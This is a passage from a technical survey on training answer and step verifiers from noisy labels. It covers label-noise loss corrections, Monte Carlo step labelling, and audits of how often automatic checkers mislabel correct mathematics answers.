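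Wang and colleagues also found that many published tests mixed up the two ways of collecting data. If a developer moves the outputs recognised as correct out of a pool, the share of correct outputs among the rest falls. A pool that was 60% correct drops to 43% after half of its correct outputs are removed. An algorithm designed for two separate samples subtracts too much if it still uses 60%. It should subtract only the loss on the correct outputs that remain, and Wang and colleagues showed that two-sample methods performed markedly worse without such an adjustment. Verifier developers can easily make the same mistake, for instance by taking the answers that a matching program accepts as positives and treating the rest as the unlabeled pool.

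Wang and colleagues recommend several measures for choosing between trained models without negatives, including the AUC of positives against the unlabeled pool, which needs no class prior. The reliability of this AUC depends on how the positives were sampled. In the example with two forms of the same step, a verifier that looks only at the form scores 0.85 on this measure, while a perfect judge of correctness scores 0.70. On the weak model's own steps, the form-only verifier has a true AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

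## Theory of loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

Counting every weak-model output as wrong produces a fully labelled training set in which some labels are wrong. Research on label noise describes such errors by two flip rates. The rate $\rho_1$ is the share of correct examples labelled 0, and $\rho_0$ is the share of wrong examples labelled 1. In the running example, the training set has 1,600 correct steps, 1,000 from the expert and 600 from the weak model. Those 600 are labelled 0, so $\rho_1 = 600/1600 = 0.375$. No wrong step is labelled 1, so $\rho_0 = 0$. With 5,000 weak-model steps instead of 1,000, 3,000 of the 4,000 correct steps are labelled 0, and $\rho_1$ rises to 0.75.

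This description also covers Monte Carlo labelling, where $\rho_0$ is above zero because a completer sometimes repairs a faulty step.

### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to alter a loss so that its average over the random label errors equals the loss on the true labels. The method needs both rates, and they must add up to less than 1:

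$$\tilde\ell(t,1) = \frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell(t,1) - \rho_1\,\ell(t,0)}{1-\rho_1-\rho_0}, \qquad \tilde\ell(t,0) = \frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell(t,0) - \rho_0\,\ell(t,1)}{1-\rho_1-\rho_0}$$

With the rates of the running example, an expert step gets the loss $1.6\,\ell(t,1) - 0.6\,\ell(t,0)$, and a weak-model step keeps the ordinary loss $\ell(t,0)$. Suppose the verifier gives a correct step a probability of 0.9. Its cross-entropy is 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0. The corrected losses are −1.21 and 2.30. Since 62.5% of correct steps are labeled 1 and 37.5% are labeled 0, the average corrected loss is 0.11, the same as the ordinary loss with true labels.

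Summing over the whole training set and dividing by 1,000 gives

$$1.6\,E_+[\ell(t,1)] + E_u[\ell(t,0)] - 0.6\,E_+[\ell(t,0)]$$

This is the unbiased positive-unlabeled risk with a weight of 1.6 instead of 0.6 on the first term. The weights differ because Natarajan's loss estimates the error on all 2,000 steps, including the expert ones, while the positive-unlabeled risk estimates it only on the weak model's pool. The pool is the more relevant target for a verifier that will score weak-model outputs. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) makes the same connection and notes that the class prior replaces the flip rate.

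Like the unbiased positive-unlabeled risk, the corrected loss can fall below zero and lead to overfitting. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) discusses both estimators as part of one family. The correction also magnifies chance variation in the data. In Natarajan and colleagues' bounds, the error due to a finite sample grows with $1/(1-\rho_1-\rho_0)$, which is 1.6 in the running example and 4 with 5,000 weak-model steps.

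Their other remedy only reweights the examples. A verifier trained on the flipped labels, with the usual cutoff of 0.5, accepts an output only if its true probability of being correct exceeds

$$\frac{1/2-\rho_0}{1-\rho_1-\rho_0}$$

That requirement is 0.8 in the running example. Giving examples labelled 1 the weight $1-\alpha$ and examples labelled 0 the weight $\alpha$, with $\alpha = (1-\rho_1+\rho_0)/2$, returns it to 0.5. Here $\alpha$ is 0.3125, so a mistake on an expert step counts 2.2 times as much as one on a weak-model step. This corrects the decision to accept or reject but not the score. A plainly correct step would score 0.79 under weighted cross-entropy, so a product of such scores still penalises long solutions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), by the same researchers, extends their methods to cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other, such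 as when wrongly accepting a step is worse than wrongly rejecting one.

### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, put the flip rates in a matrix $T$, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. For the running example, with "correct" first,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.625 & 0.375 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

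Backward correction multiplies the losses by $T^{-1}$. With two classes this is Natarajan's formula, as the top row shows.

Forward correction keeps the same loss function but adjusts the prediction to account for wrong labels. If the verifier assigns probability $p$ to a step being correct, the predicted probability that its label is 1 is $0.625p$. The loss is computed from this adjusted prediction, so it is $-\log(0.625p)$ for an expert step and $-\log(1-0.625p)$ for a weak-model step. For a plainly correct step, the observed share of 1s is 0.625, so the average loss is lowest when $0.625p = 0.625$, which gives $p = 1$. After training, the developer uses $p$ as the score.

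This loss never goes below zero, and it limits the effect of any one wrong label. A correct step scored at 0.9 and labelled 0 has a loss of 0.83 instead of 2.30, and no score can raise it above 0.98. But the guarantee is weaker than for backward correction. If the network is flexible enough, minimising the forward loss gives the same verifier as training on true labels, but for any other verifier the forward loss is not an unbiased estimate of the loss on true labels. Forward correction still usually did better in experiments by Patrini and colleagues, who suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical trouble or that the backward loss is harder to optimise.

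Forward correction does not prevent memorisation either. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that a network able to memorise its training set minimises the forward loss by predicting every label as given, including the wrong ones. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes preventing this with a lower bound on the training loss, since noisy labels imply a minimum average loss that a predictor cannot beat without memorising them. In the running example, even a perfect verifier has an average forward loss of about 0.53, because it cannot predict which correct steps are labelled 0, so a training loss well below that is a sign of memorisation.

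### When the assumed rate is wrong

With forward correction, the score of a step settles at its true probability of being correct times $(1-\rho_1)/(1-\hat\rho_1)$, capped at 1, where $\hat\rho_1$ is the developer's estimate of $\rho_1$. If the developer assumes 0.2 when the true rate is 0.375, a plainly correct step scores 0.78, and the product of ten such scores is 0.08. If the developer assumes 0.5, a step with a 40% chance of being correct scores 0.5, and every step above 80% scores 1. Underestimating the rate therefore causes wrongful rejections, while overestimating it causes wrongful acceptances. With backward correction, an overestimate leaves the average loss without a minimum, because raising the score of a plainly correct step always lowers it.

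Patrini and colleagues estimate $T$ by training a network on the noisy labels and using its predicted probabilities for the examples it most confidently assigns to each class. This requires some examples that certainly belong to each class, like the simple arithmetic steps that can reveal the class prior. Their test closest to the running example used IMDB film reviews, with 40% of the labels flipped in one class and 5% in the other. The table gives the accuracy of a small network on clean test data.

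| Training loss | Known rates | Estimated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | 82.1% | 77.0% |
| Forward correction | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Cross-entropy, uncorrected | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Clean labels gave 86.7%, so even rough estimates recovered over half of the accuracy lost to noise. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 60% of labels flipped, forward correction reached 68.4% with the true flip rates but 15.9% with estimated ones, slightly below the 17.1% of uncorrected training. A verifier has only two classes, which makes the rates easier to estimate, but its examples are much harder to judge than film reviews.

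### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no rates, at least when errors are equally common in both classes. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant $C$. For two classes,

$$\ell(t,1) + \ell(t,0) = C$$

If every label flips with probability $\rho$, an example with true loss $\ell$ has an expected loss of $(1-\rho)\ell + \rho(C-\ell)$. Averaged over the data, the noisy risk is

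$$R_{\text{noisy}} = \rho\, C + (1-2\rho)\,R$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, the verifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest true risk.

Mean absolute error, the distance $|r-p|$ between label and prediction, meets the condition because its losses for the two labels, $1-p$ and $p$, always add up to 1. Cross-entropy does not meet it, since its two losses add up to 1.39 at $p = 0.5$, 2.41 at 0.9 and 4.62 at 0.99, so label noise adds a penalty that grows with confidence. For a correct step scored at 0.9, the cross-entropy gradient on the raw score is nine times as large for a wrong label as for a right one. Under mean absolute error, both gradients have size 0.09, so the average update follows the more common label.

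Ghosh and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. With 60% of labels randomly changed, mean absolute error still gave 98.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for cross-entropy. In principle, a flexible network with unlimited data would also classify correctly under cross-entropy, because symmetric noise in two classes moves its scores towards 0.5 but not past it. But real training sets are finite, so the network ends up fitting the wrong labels.

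### Why one-sided errors need more

When only correct steps are mislabeled, a symmetric loss gives each correct step an effective weight of $1-2\rho_1$ and each wrong step a weight of 1. In the running example, the weight on correct steps is 0.25, so the verifier accepts a step only if its probability of being correct exceeds 0.8, which is the same bias as before. If $\rho_1$ is 0.75, the weight is −0.5 and training rewards the verifier for rejecting correct steps.

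Ghosh and colleagues prove that a symmetric loss can still tolerate such noise under further conditions. With two classes, both flip rates must be below one half, and some verifier must achieve zero loss on clean data, meaning it separates correct from wrong steps perfectly. They call the second condition restrictive, although mean absolute error held up fairly well in their tests with class-dependent noise.

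A developer can always meet the condition on the flip rate by giving the expert sample and the pool equal total weight. The effective flip rate is then $\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the class prior, and this is below one half however good the weak model is. Equal weighting also yields a guarantee that doesn't need perfect separation. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, show that for a symmetric loss the balanced risk measured on corrupted samples is the true balanced risk, multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In the running example,

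$$R_{\text{corrupted}} = 0.4\,R_{\text{balanced}} + 0.3\,C$$

The same relation holds for ranking if the developer pairs expert steps with pool steps and trains with a symmetric loss on the difference between their scores. This guarantee does not cover the usual Bradley–Terry loss for preference pairs, which is not symmetric. Earlier work had established that balanced error and AUC are robust to such corruption when measured directly. According to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), van Rooyen and colleagues later extended the balanced-error result to every symmetric loss, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues then analyzed both measures under a general loss.

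Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the minimiser of a symmetric loss indicates only which side of the threshold an example falls on, not its probability, so a step with a 95% chance of being correct may get the same score as one at 99%. This is a serious drawback for best-of-N selection, where the verifier has to choose among several plausible answers.

### Compromises between the losses

Mean absolute error is also slow to train. If the verifier gives a correct step a probability of 0.01 and the label is 1, the gradient that raises the raw score has a magnitude of 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.01 under mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-100 labels with each loss. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while mean absolute error never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes.

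Their generalized cross-entropy sits between the two. With $f$ for the probability that the verifier gives to the recorded label,

$$L_q = \frac{1-f^{\,q}}{q}$$

This loss approaches cross-entropy as $q$ falls to 0 and equals mean absolute error at $q = 1$. Its slope is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by $f^{\,q}$, so labels that contradict the verifier count for less. At the preferred setting of $q = 0.7$, if the verifier scores a correct step at 0.9, a mistaken label produces a slope about twice as steep as the right label would, compared with nine times as steep under cross-entropy.

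Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets such as 0.95 and 0.05. It limits how strongly a verifier fits a mistaken label, but it lowers the scores of correct steps even further. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that, under symmetric noise, backward and forward correction act like smoothing with a negative rate, which makes the targets more extreme.

The following table gives the score that a clearly correct step settles at under each loss, assuming unlimited data and the flip rates from the running example.

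| Loss | 1,000 weak-model steps ($\rho_1 = 0.375$) | 5,000 weak-model steps ($\rho_1 = 0.75$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy with smoothed labels | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0 |
| Forward or backward correction, true rates | 1 | 1 |

Generalized cross-entropy and mean absolute error amplify whichever label is more common. They help if most correct steps are labeled correct and hurt otherwise, so a developer who uses them on weak-model outputs should first balance the two samples.

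Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that, after an initial period of training on every example, ignores those whose label has a predicted probability below 0.5. In the running example, this would remove many of the mistaken zeros. But with 5,000 weak-model steps, the verifier would already be scoring correct steps low when truncation began, so the truncation would remove the expert's labels instead.

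Their results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. With 60% of labels changed uniformly, generalized cross-entropy gave 82.5% accuracy, against 79.1% for forward correction with the true rates and 74.1% for cross-entropy. With 40% of labels in certain classes changed to one similar class, generalized cross-entropy did worst, at 76.7%, against 88.1% for forward correction and 80.1% for cross-entropy. Labelling weak-model outputs as wrong is much closer to the second case. Newer designs such as the symmetrized loss in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) start from the same condition for uniform noise and extend only to some kinds of non-uniform noise.

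### A negative result for convex losses

The model matters as well as the loss. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. They proved that for any loss in a broad convex family and any symmetric flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a dataset that a weighted vote can classify perfectly, but a vote trained on it with noisy labels misclassifies half the examples. Stopping early or limiting the weights does not prevent this. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, among the losses this result covers.

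Their construction has four points in a plane, all with the true label "positive": one at $(1, 0)$, two at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ and one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is small. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four right. Once some labels flip, the mislabelled copies of the far point $(1, 0)$ give that classifier a very high loss, because a convex loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Training finds a classifier with lower loss that relies more on the second coordinate. The point at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ tilts the boundary so far that both points at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$ are misclassified.

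Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that later work wrongly blamed convexity. On the same data, minimising the same losses produces the best classifier when the model is a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule, and fails only when the model is linear. Long and Servedio had noted that an unrestricted model could avoid the failure by lowering its confidence everywhere. Their negative result therefore matters mainly for verifiers that consist of one linear layer on top of a frozen language model. A fully trained network is more flexible, but that flexibility also lets it memorise wrong labels.

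### When the flip rate depends on the example

All these corrections assume that every correct step has the same chance of a wrong label, but in Monte Carlo labelling that chance depends on how often the completer succeeds from the step. With eight continuations, a correct step has a 0.4% chance of a wrong label if the completer's success rate is 50%, and a 66% chance if it is 5%. Suppose that half the correct steps come from easy problems, where the success rate is 50%, and half from hard problems, where it is 5%, and that no wrong step is labelled correct. The average flip rate for correct steps is then 33%.

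A developer who applies forward correction with that average overcorrects the easy problems and undercorrects the hard ones. The correction damages the scores on easy problems, whose labels were already nearly all correct, by giving 0.5 to a step with a one-in-three chance of being correct. On hard problems, it raises the score of a plainly correct step only from 0.34 to 0.5, and the product of ten such scores is still about 0.001.

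Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general relation. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that an output is correct and $\bar\eta(x)$ the probability that it carries a 1, then

$$\eta(x) = \frac{\bar\eta(x) - \rho_0(x)}{1-\rho_1(x)-\rho_0(x)}$$

They also identify cases that do less harm. If the flip rate varies between examples but is the same for correct and wrong outputs, and stays below one half, the best accept-or-reject decision does not change. If errors concentrate on examples whose true class is most uncertain, and the difference between the flip rates for correct and wrong outputs meets a further condition, the ranking does not change. One-sided errors on obviously valid steps in hard problems fit neither case.

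A correct step from which the completer never reaches the right answer cannot be distinguished from a wrong step by the noisy labels alone, because both yield eight failures out of eight. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without further assumptions no method can guarantee an error below a constant proportional to the average noise rate, and that plain training on the noisy labels already achieves the best possible bound. Corrections can still help on a particular dataset, but only if their assumptions about the errors are roughly true.

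*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses examples that appear only a few times in the training data, as an unusual proof step would. If the few labels on such an example are wrong, a network trained with loss correction memorises the error. Label smoothing is safer in this case because it keeps the network from becoming fully confident in the wrong label.

### Information that restores the guarantees

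A developer can use a small set of checked examples to estimate the flip rates, if possible separately for easy and hard problems. In the running example, checking 100 randomly drawn weak-model steps would place the flip rate between about 0.33 and 0.41. The developer can also train on the checked examples directly. Patrini and colleagues did both with Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs with naturally noisy labels, 50,000 of which also had clean labels.

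| Training on Clothing1M | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noisy labels, cross-entropy | 68.9% |
| Noisy labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
| 50,000 clean labels only | 75.2% |
| Forward correction, then 50,000 clean labels | 80.4% |

The clean labels accounted for most of the gain. Correction alone added less than one point. The comparison has no run that adds clean labels without correction, so it is unclear how much correction contributed to the last row.

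Knowing the flip rate for each example is also enough, because the formula from Menon and colleagues then recovers the true probability. For Monte Carlo labels, a developer might estimate these rates by running the completer from steps of a reference solution to the same problem, which are known to be correct. This assumes that the completer succeeds equally often from other correct steps. The correction also becomes unreliable on the hardest problems. If the completer succeeds 1% of the time from a correct step, the flip rate is 92% and the formula multiplies any error in the noisy probability by 13. If it never succeeds, the labels carry no information about which steps are correct.

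With several independent labellers, the flip rates can be estimated without any checked examples. Suppose two completers label the weak model's 1,000 steps and neither ever accepts a wrong one. The first accepts 300 steps and the second accepts 200, with 100 accepted by both. The first completer's 300 steps are all correct, and the second accepted a third of them. If the second also accepts a third of the other correct steps, its 200 acceptances are a third of all correct steps, so 600 steps are correct. When labellers also accept some wrong steps, two labellers are too few, because their joint labels give three independent frequencies for five unknowns (the share of correct steps and two flip rates for each labeller). Three labellers give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

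The labellers' errors must be independent among correct steps and among wrong ones. Two completers that fail on the same hard steps violate this. If their overlap were 150 instead of 100, the estimate would drop from 600 correct steps to 400, and the missing 200 would again count as wrong. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces the overlap, and so does combining labellers that fail for different reasons, such as a completer and a human.

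## Audits of how many "wrong" labels are mistaken

Correcting for label noise requires flip rates, and the worked examples so far have used assumed values. Researchers have measured such rates, mostly in mathematics, by comparing automatic labels with the judgments of people or stronger models.

These audits report two different rates: the share of correct outputs that are labeled wrong (the flip rate), and the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken. The second also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a checker misses 10% of correct answers and rejects every wrong one. Then 9% of the rejected answers are correct if the model gets half the questions right, and 66% are if it gets 95% right.

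When every output from a weak model is labelled wrong, the share of mistaken labels equals the model's accuracy, so an audit is hardly needed. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy of two small models on four sets of problems, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench).

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | College Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
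| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86% | 52% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 96% | 84% | 47% | 41% |

### The chance that eight continuations all fail

With eight continuations per step, Monte Carlo labelling marks a correct step as wrong with probability $(1-q)^8$, where $q$ is the completer's success rate from that step.

| Completer's success rate $q$ | Chance that a correct step is labelled wrong | Continuations needed to bring that below 5% |
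|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 85% | 149 |

Even the 6% in the first row adds up over a long solution. If $q$ is 0.3 at each of ten correct steps, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them gets the label "wrong".

Sampling more continuations also makes it more likely that the completer will recover from a wrong step at least once, which gets the step labeled correct. If it recovers from a particular mistake 2% of the time, the wrong step is labeled correct 15% of the time with eight continuations and 95% of the time with 149.

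*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same binomial model and lets the success rate vary from step to step. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a step where all eight completions fail still has an expected success rate of 10%. Eight failures are therefore good evidence that the completer rarely succeeds from that step, but not that the step is wrong.

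### Step labels compared with human labels

The first audit, in *Math-Shepherd*, compared manual labels for 160 steps from GSM8K solutions with hard labels from four continuations per step. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer, 86% of the hard labels were right. Larger completers gave better labels, and the paper predicts that stronger ones would improve them further.

*SPARE* (2025) repeated the comparison on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 from the harder MATH dataset. Monte Carlo labels were 87.3% accurate on GSM8K and 76.4% on MATH. More than 80% of the wrong steps were labelled wrong, and more than 80% of the steps labelled correct were correct. A smaller share of the correct steps were labelled correct, so the errors were mainly false negatives, meaning correct steps labelled wrong.

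In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared completers of different strength on 50 randomly chosen problems from the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. With eight continuations per step, two 7-billion-parameter completers produced labels that were 78% and 80% accurate. Two completers ten times that size reached 83% and 85%.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with the human labels on a subset of PRM800K's test data and got much lower figures.

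| Completer | Accuracy of hard labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B | 65.5% | 0.698 |
| Math 1.5B Instruct | 66.5% | 0.650 |
| Math 7B | 64.6% | 0.674 |
| Math 7B Instruct | 66.5% | 0.671 |
| General 7B Instruct | 61.0% | 0.521 |
| General 14B Instruct | 61.0% | 0.551 |
| General 32B Instruct | 63.1% | 0.549 |

Among the general-purpose models, more than quadrupling the size added two points of accuracy. The smallest math model did better than the largest general-purpose one.

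The gap between the two PRM800K audits probably comes from how each team chose steps and handled the "neutral" ones, which make up 12% of the dataset. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of steps. Lightman and colleagues report that 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, so labelling every step correct would be about 73% accurate on the whole dataset. If the test subset has a similar mix, that rule would beat all seven completers. If neutral steps count as correct, it would also beat the four single completers that Wang and colleagues tested. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of label quality unless the share of correct steps is also known.

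Ding and colleagues recorded whether completers located the first mistake in a solution too early or too late. They used ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions in which human annotators had marked the first mistake, if any. Four completers, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen2.5-Math family, each ran eight continuations from every step. The first step from which none succeeded was the predicted location of the mistake. A prediction that was too early meant that a correct step was labeled "wrong", and one that was too late meant that a wrong step passed as correct. They also had each completer attempt the bare question 16 times and used its success rate to measure how hard the question was for it.

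Calls that placed the mistake too early clustered on questions that the completer rarely solved, as the formula $(1-q)^8$ predicts. The more capable Qwen completer's late calls clustered on questions it usually solved, where it could also repair a faulty step. The Llama completer's late calls were spread more evenly over easy and hard questions. Both completers tended to place the mistake slightly too late on questions they usually solved, so the remaining errors were mostly false positive labels.

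In total, the predicted location was wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama 3.1 8B and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before a correction that reduced both figures. These rates look much worse than the step accuracies above, partly because one wrong step label is enough for a solution to count as mislabeled. If each step label were independently right 90% of the time, 52% of seven-step solutions would have at least one wrong label.

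### Why stronger completers do not solve the problem

A completer can fail from a correct step if it is weak, or succeed from a wrong step if it is strong. Wang and colleagues give an example of the second case, in a problem that asks for the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from these factors and ends with a fraction. A strong one finds that they do not yield whole numbers, tries 19 × 7 and reaches the correct answer, 205, so the faulty step is labeled "correct".

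The following illustration uses invented success rates, eight continuations per step and a dataset in which 75% of steps are correct.

| Completer | Success from a correct step | Success from a wrong step | Correct steps labelled wrong | Wrong steps labelled correct | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 43% | 8% | 66% |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 0.4% | 34% | 91% |
| Strong | 95% | 50% | 0% | 99.6% | 75% |

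Label accuracy rises and then falls as the completer improves. A completer that can recover from any error labels every step correct, so its accuracy equals the share of steps that are correct. This may explain why *Math-Shepherd* found that larger completers helped, while later comparisons with stronger models found little or no gain. The 2023 models used in *Math-Shepherd* still failed on many school math problems.

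Reasoning models come close to the last row. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the completer, and it marked more than 98% of steps correct. Ordinary completers had marked about 80% of steps correct in their own training data. Replacing an old completer with a current reasoning model may therefore remove most false negative labels, but also most true negatives.

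Two other results support this account. Xie and colleagues had a language model discard successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step under review, which raised the accuracy of the 7B general completer's labels from 61% to as much as 71%. Discarding successes can only change labels from "correct" to "wrong", so at least 10% of the original labels were false positives. Wang and colleagues kept only the steps on which two completers agreed. Accuracy was 82% with two weak completers, 86% with two strong ones, and 94% to 95% with one of each. Selecting easy steps should have helped all these pairs about equally, so the larger gain from mixed pairs suggests that weak and strong completers make different mistakes.

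Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem. The completer's success rate on the question alone is easy to measure and indicates how well they match. A very low rate suggests a risk of false negative labels, and a very high rate suggests a risk of false positives.

### Agreement with a model judge

Auditing a full training set with human labels is too expensive, so Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team compared two automatic methods. They labelled 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo continuations and separately asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check each step. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of these solutions, and in about half of another set of three million.

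When the two methods disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates on the 860,000 solutions must add up to at least 60%. The comparison is not enough to determine each method's error rate. If the judge was wrong on 30% of solutions, for example, the Monte Carlo labels were wrong on at least 30%.

On ProcessBench, the judge recognised 91% to 97% of the fully correct solutions but located the first mistake in only 63% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and 37% of those from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Many of its disagreements with the Monte Carlo labels may therefore be real mistakes that it overlooked. Because it recognises most correct solutions, the judge is more useful for finding false negative labels. If it approves a whole solution but the Monte Carlo method marks one of the steps wrong, that label is worth rechecking.

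### Correct answers that a checker rejected

The largest audit of answer matching is in *TinyV*. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. They collected the 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format but failed Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. They had two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok 3 mini, review each rejection, and counted an answer as correct only if both models approved it.

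They found that 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. These came from 40,000 problems, which is 42% of the problems with at least one rejected response. The team then read 200 of the responses found to be correct and disagreed with the two judges on one. They did not check responses that either judge had not accepted, so the true share may be higher than 38.5%.

The most common cause of mistaken "wrong" labels was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In one source, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

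The 38% is a share of rejected responses only, although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all model responses. The 87,000 mistaken rejections are less than 9% of the total, which is more than a million responses. A developer who used the rejected responses as negative examples would still have mislabelled more than a third of them.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did a smaller audit of a dataset of supposedly incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which other researchers had collected to test training on entirely wrong labels. They found eight correct answers in a random sample of 20. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the dataset's answers with those lists, and used GPT-5 to catch equivalent forms that the symbolic comparison had missed.

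This procedure removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. For 9.0% of the original data, the reference answer was incomplete because the problem had more than one valid answer. Most of the other removals involved equivalent answers in a different form. Zhu and Kang found no mistakes in a final sample of 100 judgments by GPT-5, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

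The 16.4% is approximate. It may be too high because GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers, causing the procedure to remove answers that really were wrong. Zhu and Kang accepted this because they wanted a clean set of wrong answers rather than an exact count. The figure may also be too low because the procedure may have missed some correct answers. If the true share were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time.

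Other audits measured the flip rate directly. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but 42% to 65% on general-science questions. The rate also depends on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

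Whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on the kind of checker. On 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests for code mostly err by accepting faulty programs. But 62% of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak test suites were defective, rejecting even the reference solution.

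### Errors in the reference labels

Human labels, the standard in most of these audits, contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate from the developers of the DeepSeekMath model that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. If those errors were independent of the errors in an automatic method, a method with true accuracy $a$ would agree with the human labels at a rate of

$$0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.2 + 0.6a$$

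Even perfect labels would then appear only 80% accurate. The 61% to 67% in Xie and colleagues' comparison would correspond to a true accuracy of 68% to 78%. But the 94% to 95% that Wang and colleagues measured for mixed pairs would be impossible. Either the human labels for their 50 problems were much more accurate than the estimate, or people and completers tend to make mistakes on the same steps. In the second case, an audit overstates the accuracy of the automatic labels.

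Before the main phase of labelling for PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues screened each annotator with 30 test questions, checking that they marked the steps that researchers considered wrong. This screening guards against overlooked mistakes but does less to detect annotators who reject correct steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had two annotators label a fifth of its solutions. The researchers lost about 20% of the data by excluding annotators who agreed poorly with others and problems flagged as ambiguous.

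Annotators also need a definition of a wrong step. The same project counted a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if no one could reach the solution without undoing it. A true statement that leads to a dead end is a mistake by that definition, but auditors who checked only for truth would count its "wrong" label as a false negative. Two careful audits of the same labels could therefore produce different error rates.

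In some datasets, the reference is the main source of error. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries written by people. One researcher proposed corrections, a second verified them, and a third helped settle disagreements. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

### From an error rate to a trained verifier

The same error rate can lead to very different verifiers, depending on which correct steps are mislabelled. A well-fitted verifier still accepts plainly correct steps when 10% of correct steps are labelled "wrong" at random, but if the same number of errors all fall on one recognisable kind of step, it learns to reject that kind entirely.

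The measured errors tend to cluster. Early calls in Ding and colleagues' audit cluster on hard questions, and the mistaken rejections in *TinyV* cluster by source and notation. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. An overall error rate doesn't show this pattern, so a developer needs separate rates by difficulty, source and form of answer.

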